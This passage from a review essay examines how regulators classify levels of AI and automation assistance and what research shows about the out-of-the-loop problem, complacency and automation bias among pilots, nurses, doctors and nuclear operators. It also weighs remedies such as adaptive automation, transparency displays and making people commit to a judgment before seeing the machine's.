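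More recent documents keep that order but add a level below it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed new issue of the concept paper that extends the guidance to Level 3. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) listed a new Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with the user or feeding into decisions. Level 1 is still "augmentation and assistance", so augmentation is now the lowest level at which the software works directly with a person. An EASA announcement also described everything in Level 1 as enhancing human capabilities, so in aviation "enhancement" can include a recommendation.

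The concept paper defines borderline cases more carefully than the other two documents. A system that sorts information, or even predicts what will happen next, stays at 1A. It moves to 1B once it helps the pilot choose between courses of action, even if the only choice is whether to accept or amend a suggested radio frequency. A system that carries out the pilot's decision, for instance by configuring the aircraft for landing, is at 2A. However, one note makes the boundary between Levels 1 and 2 less clear by allowing some automatic action at Level 1 too.

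A system has the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. These rules are sensible for approving equipment, but they mean that the label may not describe what a pilot is doing at a given moment. A system that both sorts weather reports and lands the aircraft has the level of its landing function even while the pilot is only reading about the weather.

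The upper levels depend on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At 2A, a pilot can abandon a landing that the system has decided to continue. At 2B, a virtual co-pilot could take over some decisions and renegotiate who does what. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) puts the critical threshold between those two levels, because 2B has no equivalent in today's civil cockpits. That threshold reasonably marks where the technology becomes unfamiliar, but people's performance may not change most at the same point.

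### The three schemes side by side

The table sorts the three schemes by stage. Some entries are interpretations, since none of the regulators wrote its categories with the others in mind.

| Stage | What the machine does | Working term | Medicine | Nuclear power | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Highlights or sorts data | Enhancement | Assistive | 1, if safety is not at stake | 1A, augmentation |
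| Analysing it | Gives a risk score | Augmentation | Augmentative | 1, if safety is not at stake | 1A, augmentation |
| Analysing it | Gives a firm diagnosis | Augmentation | Autonomous I | 1, if safety is not at stake | 1A, augmentation |
| Selecting an action | Recommends an action, which a person carries out | Augmentation | Autonomous I | 2, augmented, if safety is at stake | 1B, assistance |
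| Selecting and carrying out | Acts once a person approves | Machine decision | Autonomous I | Between 2 and 3 | 2A |
| Selecting and carrying out | Acts unless a person vetoes | Machine decision | Autonomous II | 3 | 2A or 2B |
| Selecting and carrying out | Acts while a person monitors | Machine decision | Autonomous III | 3 | 2A, 2B or 3A |

"Augmentation" or "augmentative" covers sorting data in aviation, scoring a risk in medicine and recommending an action in nuclear power, so a reader who sees that "augmentation" improved performance has to find out what the machine did.

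The working definition is also broad, covering both a diagnosis, which belongs to the analysis stage, and a recommended drug, which belongs to the selection stage. A doctor who receives only a diagnosis still has to think of possible treatments and choose one, whereas a doctor who receives a recommendation can just agree. If people do worse once the machine starts recommending actions, that change would happen within augmentation, and a study that compared augmentation as a whole with machine decisions could miss it. Evidence on that step therefore has to be sorted by stage, whatever term the researchers used.

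### Helping people or replacing them

Economists often contrast augmentation with automation. They say a technology augments workers if it complements them, for example by making each hour of their work more valuable, and automates their work if it replaces them. This distinction depends on what happens to the demand for labour, not on the stage at which the machine works.

Suppose an automatic pump lets each nurse look after four patients instead of two. The hospital could treat twice as many patients with the same nurses, or the same number of patients with half the nurses. The pump makes the same decisions in either case. Software that only flags abnormal readings is at the bottom of every scale in the table, but it could still replace someone whose whole job was to watch the monitors.

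In human factors, the same system can both automate and augment. Software that scores a patient's risk, for example, automates part of the analysis and augments the doctor's decision.

A similar contrast can apply within a single decision. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe automating as replacing people to some degree and supporting as enhancing them. They argue that designers who mean to support a decision often automate it by accident. In a typical tool, the software analyzes the problem and presents a recommendation, and the person's role becomes reviewing that analysis and trying to make sense of it.

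Holmberg and colleagues describe two alternatives to the typical tool that recommends a diagnosis first. A "reflection machine" prompts the doctor with questions about their own reasoning, such as what would have to be true for the diagnosis to be wrong. "Evaluative AI" sets out the evidence for and against several diagnoses but recommends none of them. The reflection machine is close to enhancement, because the assessment remains the doctor's. Evaluative AI and the typical tool are both augmentation, although Holmberg and colleagues would expect them to affect how hard people think in quite different ways. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own.

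### Whether the machine needs the person

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a test that applies regardless of the kind of help the machine gives: whether the process can produce its output if the person does nothing. If it cannot, the person's involvement is *constitutive*. If the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it, the involvement is *corrective*. They would reserve "in the loop" for constitutive involvement and "on the loop" for corrective involvement.

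| Arrangement | Who selects the action | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Person | Nothing happens |
| Augmentation | Person, perhaps following a recommendation | Nothing happens |
| Machine decision with approval | Machine | Nothing happens |
| Machine decision with veto or monitoring | Machine | The machine acts |

The test divides machine decisions between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those levels, while the scale presents the change as one more increment. The test is far easier to apply than the AMA's definitions, since an engineer can often get the answer by not touching the screen and seeing what happens. But it gives the same result for the first three rows, so it can't replace the other terms.

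The answer also depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver's involvement is constitutive for lane changes and corrective for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but if the driver can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, Baum and Laux still count that as a form of corrective involvement, which they call anticipatory.

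The test doesn't measure how well a person is involved. A doctor who approves every dose with hardly a glance is constitutive, but does not oversee anything. Baum and Laux connect this to European law. The EU's data protection rules restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a purely formal approval might seem to satisfy them. The AI Act instead requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person who can intervene may protect the public better than a bored person who must approve each decision. This is plausible, but the argument is conceptual, and how people behave in the two roles is an empirical question.

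### Hard cases

Software that sorts data can also hide some of it. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, discusses using AI to filter alarms in nuclear control rooms, where a disturbance can set off so many at once that they overwhelm the operators. Operators often read the pattern of alarms to get an overview of the plant. If the software moves the important alarms to the top and leaves the rest visible, that is enhancement. If it removes the rest, that is augmentation, because it has judged that they do not matter and the operators are working from that judgment, whether they know it or not. Yet aviation's rules would classify both versions as 1A, and in medicine a filter that showed no score would probably count as assistive.

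Enhancement can also make people dependent on a machine even when it hides nothing from them. Baum and Laux describe surgeons who use an augmented-reality display to see structures beneath tissue and bone. If the display only shows the structures, the surgeon still makes the assessment, but could not have made it without the machine. If it also labels the tissue, for instance as tumour or healthy, it provides both enhancement and augmentation.

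A risk score is harder to classify when a hospital attaches a rule to it. Suppose software scores each patient's risk of septic shock from 0 to 100, and a protocol requires drug treatment at 70 or above. The AMA would class the software as augmentative because its output is a score. But if staff must follow the protocol, a score of 74 leaves the nurse nothing to decide, and the machine is effectively making the decision. If staff can depart from the protocol and sometimes do, the arrangement is augmentation, so the same software could belong to different categories in two hospitals.

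The causal test does not fully resolve this. If the process ends with the drug, the nurse's involvement is constitutive, since someone has to start the pump. If it ends with the instruction to treat, the nurse has no part in it, and the main human contribution came from whoever set the threshold at 70. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the *SCHUFA* case and, as Baum and Laux note, held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision.

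Another awkward case is a recommendation that people nearly always accept. A high acceptance rate might mean that doctors have stopped thinking, or that the software is usually right. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A careful doctor who rejects 15 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones accepts 985. A doctor who never checks accepts all 1,000. Their acceptance rates, 98.5% and 100%, are nearly the same, but the second doctor's patients receive 20 wrong treatments instead of 5.

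Both arrangements formally count as augmentation if the doctors carry out the treatment. But the NRC requires a person to have "vetted" the recommendation, and the AMA requires a doctor's judgment at Level I. Those conditions depend on the person's behaviour as well as the software's design, so a manufacturer cannot guarantee them. To find out whether doctors meet them, a hospital would have to check what doctors do with wrong recommendations.

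The same problem is more acute when a person has ten seconds to veto a machine's action. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a prototype assistant for airport control towers that can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. In any such arrangement, the machine decides and the person's role is to correct it. How useful the veto is depends on whether the person can act in time. The AMA's Level II requires a "reasonable opportunity" to stop the action, and ten seconds may be enough for a controller who is already watching the runway. It is not enough for a nurse who needs forty seconds to reach the pump from the next room. For that nurse, the pump is effectively at Level III, because it will have changed the dose before anyone can object.

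## The out-of-the-loop performance problem

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the delay in noticing a failure, or the poorer recovery from it, that results from watching a machine do a task instead of doing it by hand. Suppose one nurse spends the evening setting the rate of a blood-pressure drug by hand, while another, with a similar patient, watches a pump do it. If the drug line then comes loose on both patients, the second nurse may notice later, or be worse at steadying the pressure afterwards, as a result of having only watched.

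The out-of-the-loop problem differs from ordinary error in that the operator does worse than someone who had been doing the task. A nurse could misread a label with or without a pump, so that is ordinary error. Loss of skill over months is also a separate problem, though many writers list it among the causes of the out-of-the-loop problem. A nurse with good skills can lose track of a patient within an hour, and more practice at setting drips would not help with that.

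### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is only five pages long. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable and automate what they can. The operator keeps whatever they could not work out how to automate.
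2. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system, and to take over or call for help when it goes wrong.
3. People are bad at monitoring something on which very little happens.
4. Skills and knowledge fade without use, and a person who only watches does not build up a detailed picture of what the process is doing.
5. A takeover usually comes when something unusual has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation does.
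6. The hardest cases therefore reach a badly prepared person, and the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

The first two premises describe engineering practice, and Bainbridge offers no survey to show how common that practice was. The fifth is close to common sense, though some takeovers follow a trivial fault such as a failed sensor. The third and fourth are empirical claims about people, and the evidence for them is uneven.

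Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. That is a little strong, since people in vigilance experiments typically miss more signals as time passes but still catch some. The decline is still a good reason to give the job to an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

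The evidence on skill is more indirect. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. These studies show that experience improves control. Bainbridge also claims that experienced operators who stop practising become inexperienced again, which is plausible, but gives no citation for it.

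Bainbridge's claim about the operator's picture of the process rests partly on her earlier research. Operators keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Some manual operators came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to take over within a minute doesn't have time to do this.

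Bainbridge also argues that it is odd to ask a person to check a computer's decisions if the computer was installed because it decides better than people. She calls this "an impossible task", but that goes too far, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. For example, a nurse who could not calculate the ideal dose can still see that the patient is getting worse.

Operators did not always welcome the new role. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

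### Controllers against monitors

If Bainbridge is right, people who watch a system should notice its failures later than people who control it. The usual test is a tracking task, in which a participant uses a stick to keep a cursor on a target. At some point the computer changes how the cursor responds, as if a car's steering had become sluggish, and the participant has to report the change.

In the simplest versions, people controlling the system notice a change much sooner than people monitoring it. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, found that controllers noticed the change in about a second, while people who only watched took three to five times as long. They also disconnected the stick two seconds before the change and showed participants a recording instead. These participants kept moving the stick but were about as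 slow as those who only watched. The controllers' faster detection evidently depended on seeing the system respond to what they did, not just on being busy.

Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, tested whether controllers also learn something that monitors do not. They divided eighteen students into three groups for six days. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored an autopilot for three, another did the reverse, and the third monitored throughout. Controllers detected changes faster and more accurately than monitors. Students who had controlled first also became better monitors than those who had only monitored. Monitoring first did not reliably help students who then took control. These results fit Bainbridge's concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. However, the groups were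 tiny and the task was very simple.

Each trial in that experiment lasted only 150 seconds and contained about five failures. The monitors had little time to get bored and good reason to expect failures, so declining vigilance cannot explain much of their disadvantage. Kessel and Wickens thought that controllers benefited from feeling their own hands adapt to the change. The details are unsettled. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, reports that detection did not get worse when Kessel and Wickens removed the stick's resistance in another experiment.

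A more realistic task gave the opposite result. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had fifteen professional pilots land a simulated airliner by hand, on autopilot, or with the autopilot controlling only its sideways course or only its pitch. The pilots detected failures significantly faster in whatever the autopilot was controlling. Gawron notes that every failure they missed was in something they were flying by hand.

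Hand-flying an airliner is hard work, which might explain why those pilots missed things. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, tested this on five people by adding a second task. The second task made detection worse for both controllers and monitors, but the controllers were still faster, so workload alone probably does not explain the reversal. The pilots also had to spot a different kind of failure, a gradual drift off course that shows up on the instruments whoever is flying, while the students had to spot a change in how the system handled.

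William Rouse proposed a sensible reconciliation in 1981, which Gawron endorses. Controlling helps people detect a failure if it gives them direct clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues, but otherwise it only adds work.

A recent experiment fits this fairly well. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), twenty airline pilots flew a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot met a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The engine failure showed on the instruments, and pilots took just over 20 seconds to notice it in both cases. The ice was not obvious on the displays, and pilots took an average of 70 seconds to notice it by hand and 78 on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).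 Eight pilots on autopilot and two flying by hand noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, meaning that its wings were losing lift. The two flying by hand apparently noticed so late because they had been correcting for the ice without realising it.

### When the machine had been making the decisions

Most of these experiments involve steering, and they focus more on detecting a failure than on dealing with it. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris studied a decision task instead, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants worked on a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. After the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program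 worked.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the out-of-the-loop performance problem was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in the program's choices instead of working out their own. They inferred this cause, and other explanations are possible, because taking control away from people can also change what feedback they get and how closely they watch.

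### Other ways to lose the thread

An experiment in which two programs gave the same advice provides better evidence on passive processing. José Kerstholt and Peter Passenier had thirty maritime students diagnose faults in a simulated ship's systems. Some used a program that made them enter readings from the affected subsystems, and others used one that produced the diagnosis automatically. Students with the automatic program took more incorrect actions, as Gawron reports. After the experimenters removed the programs, the students who had entered readings also approached problems in a more structured way.

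Attention is separate from how often an operator checks the machine. A nurse might look at the pump every thirty seconds without thinking about any of the readings. Attention can decline during a long watch, as in Mackworth's experiments, or through complacency.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose a patient is slowly bleeding and the pump keeps raising the dose to hold the blood pressure steady. A nurse setting the dose by hand would notice having to raise it repeatedly, but a nurse who watches only the pressure sees a normal number until the pump reaches its limit and the pressure collapses. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is out of hand.

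Finally, people can be wrong about what the automation is currently set to do. Many machines have several *modes*, in which the same input has different effects, and mistaking one for another is called mode confusion. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, describe a possible case from 1992, when the crew of an Airbus A320 may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 150 knots, 3.3 degrees is only about 900 feet per minute. People can make this mistake while actively using the automation, not just while passively monitoring it, but they are more likely to make it if they haven't been following the machine's changes of mode.

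### The automation conundrum

Endsley later generalised the problem as the "automation conundrum". As the National Academies glossary quotes it, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. A system has more automation if it automates more functions, or does so for longer periods, at higher levels or over longer sequences of tasks.

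Fixing most of a pump's faults may make nurses worse at handling the faults that remain. The fixes can still reduce harm overall if few enough failures remain. Suppose the old pump fails 100 times a year and nurses catch 90 of the failures in time, so 10 patients are harmed. If the new pump fails 10 times a year and nurses catch only half of the failures, 5 patients are harmed. If it fails 40 times and they catch half, 20 are harmed, twice as many as with the old pump.

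The conundrum gives the direction of the change in people but not its size, so it is not enough to show whether a particular improvement is worth making. It also generalises from a body of research, and the pooled evidence on how performance changes with the degree of automation needs to be discussed separately.

### Air France 447

A single crash can illustrate how the out-of-the-loop problem might unfold, but it is weak evidence of how much the problem contributed to the crash. Some writers attribute the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 to the problem, for example, but nobody can know whether the same pilots would have coped if the automation had been doing less beforehand.

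### Handing work back

If people lose track because they have too little to do, a designer could give some of the work back. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where manual control would be impractical. *Adaptive automation* shifts work between the person and the machine automatically. The pump might hand the dosing to the nurse for ten minutes every two hours, and take it back early if several alarms went off at once. If the nurse chooses when to switch, the automation is *adaptable*.

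O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research for the NRC in *Adaptive Automation* and found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of what the automation was doing. It also helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, which matters most here, but they found only limited research on this.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive or adaptable automation with fixed automation or manual control. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive effect means the results were better with adaptive or adaptable automation.

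| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An effect of 0.30 would put the average person with an adaptive system at about the 62nd percentile of the comparison group. That would be well worth having, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

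The estimates are rounded, and the failure category mixes situation awareness scores with actual recoveries. The comparison group also includes manual control, so the average does not isolate whether adaptive automation beats fixed automation when the machine fails, which is what matters for the out-of-the-loop problem.

The benefits seem to depend on what triggers the switch. In Johnson's analysis, systems that responded to the person's state, such as signs of high workload, had the largest benefits, and those that responded to poor performance had the smallest and least consistent. Johnson cites experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues in which performance-based switching sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety.

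Each time a machine hands back control, the person may not notice that they have to take over. If a pump returns control while the nurse is busy with another patient, the nurse may assume the pump is still setting the dose while the pump waits for the nurse to set it. A system that often switches control between person and machine therefore needs a very clear signal of which one is in control.

### Showing what the machine is doing

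Another remedy is to make the automation easier to follow without changing the division of work. Designers call this transparency, but Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that the word has two nearly opposite meanings. In human factors, it means that people can observe the automation's goals, activities and limits. In fields such as computer networking, it means that people can forget the technology is there. A pump that silently corrects every change in blood pressure is transparent in the second sense, and that can leave a nurse out of the loop.

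*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most realistic tests of the first kind of transparency. Licensed crews took part in three experiments in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole plant. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what automatic devices were doing to individual components, such as a controller adjusting something or a safety interlock blocking an action. In the third, the automation carried out whole operating procedures, and separate displays of its activity did not improve performance.

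The third experiment differed from the others in both the automation and the displays, so it does not show that transparency fails for more capable systems. But it does give reason not to assume that transparency will work for them. A display can use one symbol to show that a valve is closing, but an explanation of why software chose a procedure and what it will do next takes much more of the operator's attention.

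Military research on software agents has had similarly mixed results. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a leading model of transparency, which specifies what an agent should reveal about its plans, reasoning and expected outcomes. The extra information improved task performance in some experiments but not in others, and its effects on situation awareness were small or absent when measured. Designers had also implemented the model inconsistently, so the experiments did not all test the same thing.

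Automation can be made transparent through touch as well as through text on a screen. In the icing experiment by van den Eijkel and colleagues, the control column moved whenever the autopilot made a correction, as it does in most current aircraft but not in some newer designs. Of the thirteen pilots who kept their hands on the column while the autopilot flew, only two failed to notice the ice before the aircraft began to stall, compared with six of the seven who did not keep their hands on it. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so part of the difference may be that the more watchful ones held on.

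## Complacency and automation bias

Unlike the out-of-the-loop problem, complacency and automation bias concern how people use a machine's output. They do harm when the machine keeps running as usual but its output is wrong.

Complacency means checking the machine too little, while *automation bias* means using the machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Suppose a pump's pressure sensor has slipped and the screen shows a steady, normal reading. A nurse who has not taken the patient's pressure by hand all shift may be complacent. Suppose instead that software diagnoses septic shock in a patient who is bleeding from a wound. A doctor who orders the drug for septic shock without looking at the wound shows automation bias, even after reading the screen every five minutes.

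Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds:

- **Omission errors.** The machine gives no alert, so the person does not act. The slipped sensor sets off no alarm, and the nurse takes the silence to mean that all is well.
- **Commission errors.** The person follows wrong advice, as the doctor does with the bleeding patient.

Complacency can lead to omission errors, so it overlaps with automation bias. A doctor who makes a commission error by accepting the software's wrong diagnosis of a patient with a bleeding wound may never have looked at the wound, or may have seen the blood and given it less weight than the diagnosis. A reminder to look would help only in the first case.

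Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes how US Army Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three people, after the Patriot system classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the classification and training that put too little emphasis on verifying it.

### Complacency with competing tasks

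*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people worked on a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

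For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the missed malfunctions very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing.

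Simple boredom is a poor explanation, because the people who missed things were the busy ones. They seem to have spent their attention on the work that needed their hands. A nurse with one pump and nothing else to do might monitor it well, while a nurse with four patients might not. (In a car, the competing task may be a phone.)

The experiment also compared steady automation with changeable automation, rather than good with bad. Some people in the constant condition had a routine that kept missing a lot, so they had good reason to keep watching it. Steady performance may therefore make people less watchful even when the machine is mediocre.

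### How much checking is enough

It can be sensible to check a reliable machine only rarely, because checks take time. A nurse who looked at a reliable pump every minute would neglect other patients. A researcher therefore needs a standard for how often someone should have checked before calling them complacent.

A simple model gives one. Suppose each check costs *c*, the pump develops a fault *λ* times an hour on average, and an unnoticed fault does harm *h* for every hour it lasts. A nurse who checks every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* an hour on checking. A fault lasts *T*/2 hours on average before the next check, so the expected harm is *λhT*/2 an hour. The sum of the two is smallest when

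T = √(2c / λh).

If the pump develops one fault every 100 hours, and an hour of wrong dosing is as bad as having to make 800 checks, the nurse should check every half hour. For a pump with a quarter as many faults, the right interval is an hour. A nurse who follows this rule will take an average of 30 minutes to find a fault in the more reliable pump, compared with 15 in the old one. Slower detection with a more reliable machine is therefore not enough to show complacency.

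The right standard for judging complacency depends on the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds that it is the same however reliable the automation is. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but became more efficient over time. If experience of a reliable machine breeds complacency, they should have become less efficient. They may have been learning the task.

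Poor monitoring therefore seems real, but complacency is only one explanation for it. The argument that rare checking is rational is also more convincing for omission errors than for commission errors, because guarding against a missed alarm requires watching everything, while a person who has just received advice knows exactly what to check and may need only a glance.

### Automation bias in simulated cockpits

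The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka led much of the early work on automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues gave professional pilots opportunities for both kinds of error in a simulated modern cockpit. The pilots often "remembered" seeing signs that they had expected but that had not been there. Stein reports that, in the same research programme, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine on the basis of a false automated alert did so in the simulator.

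These pilots had no comparison group working without automation. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment that included one, although its participants were students, not pilots. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

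The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, gave no advice on six and gave wrong advice on six. The table combines these 12 failures, and their scores were calculated by subtraction.

| Events | Number | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid improved the overall score but caused errors that students would rarely have made without it. On the six events it failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. On the six events where it gave wrong advice, students followed the advice an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never followed it. Comparing the two groups on those last six events is a little unfair, since students without the aid had no bad advice to resist.

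Overconfidence in the aid does not explain these results. The aid announced 94% of events, but its users guessed on average that it announced about 81%, and they still relied on it to tell them when to act.

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey proposed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects in which attention plays the central role. This explanation fits the finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. It is also consistent with the pilots' false memories, since a person can look at an instrument with too little attention to register what it shows.

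Skitka's results fit poorly with the simplest version of the attention account, in which people stop watching the gauges to concentrate on something else. Students with the aid were not measurably better at their main task, tracking the target, than students without it, and they found the work just as difficult.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

NEJM Clinician summarises a recent trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

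Training and the freedom to ignore the chatbot were not enough to protect these doctors from its wrong advice. But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so the gap in performance combines the harm from the errors with the loss of some useful help. Isolating the harm would also require measuring how doctors do with no advice.

Stein describes a randomised study with such a baseline, in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement was not statistically significant. In another experiment, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms fell from 57% to 48% when they used a system that researchers had deliberately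 made inaccurate.

Those averages do not show whether doctors abandoned a right answer or failed to find one. In several studies, clinicians gave a diagnosis both before and after the advice. By Stein's count, they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of consultations. These changes are the clearest evidence of commission errors in medicine, because the doctor had already reached the right answer.

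Stein concludes from two systematic reviews that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but still make both kinds of error. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias among experts too. Experts may be less vulnerable partly because of how they use explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university department's account of its own research, describes physicians using an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt the AI's reasoning.

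These trials all measure what doctors do when the advice is wrong, not how often it is wrong in a hospital. Planted errors can also be far more common than real ones, which might exaggerate the harm per hundred patients but might also make doctors more suspicious than they would be after a year of good advice.

### Warnings and practice

Skitka tested whether telling people about the problem reduces it. The 144 students in the study worked alone or in pairs with an aid like the one in the first experiment. Some were told that they could verify its advice, some that they must, and some were told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared with every piece of advice.

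Students who had heard about the errors followed wrong advice 2.59 times out of six on average, about a third less than the 3.84 for those with the ordinary training. They did not make significantly fewer omission errors. The order to verify, the prompt on the screen and the second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. This largely supports Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although they evidently can reduce it.

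The difference between the two errors makes sense, because people warned about bad advice need to be careful only when advice arrives, while people warned about missing alerts have to be careful all the time as they do something else.

Letting people experience an automated aid's failures may reduce over-reliance more than describing those failures. The psychologist Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people who used a decision aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its advice, but still not everything they needed to. Stein reports a similar pattern in aviation, where deliberate failures in training reduce over-reliance more than warnings do, without eliminating it.

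Such training takes simulator time, and trainees who see too many failures may start to reject good advice. The benefits may also fade after months of working with a machine that almost never fails, and researchers cannot detect this in a single laboratory session.

Warnings can also be specific to the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings were averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

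That is a useful gain for a cheap intervention, though the interval is wide and the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light is also a second machine that doctors can rely on too much. If the three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a wrong diagnosis gets a green light, and a doctor may check it less closely than they would without the light.

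### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. For example, a doctor would enter a diagnosis before the software displayed "septic shock". This ensures that someone has looked at the patient without knowing the software's answer, and it exposes disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden.

Whether people see a system's output before or after forming their own judgment can affect how well they check it. Baum and Laux note that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form their judgment independently of the system or by starting from its output. Two people with the same formal power over a decision can differ in this respect. A doctor who starts from the software's diagnosis may be unable to say afterwards what the evidence alone would have suggested.

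In the Columbia DBMI research, clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians deferred especially strongly when explanations came first. Deferring to a correct suggestion helps the patient, so the effect on the joint accuracy of doctor and software depends on how often each is right.

Designers call such techniques *cognitive forcing*. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of it in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A hospital that adopted one could expect complaints, and some doctors would probably type in any diagnosis to get to the software's answer.

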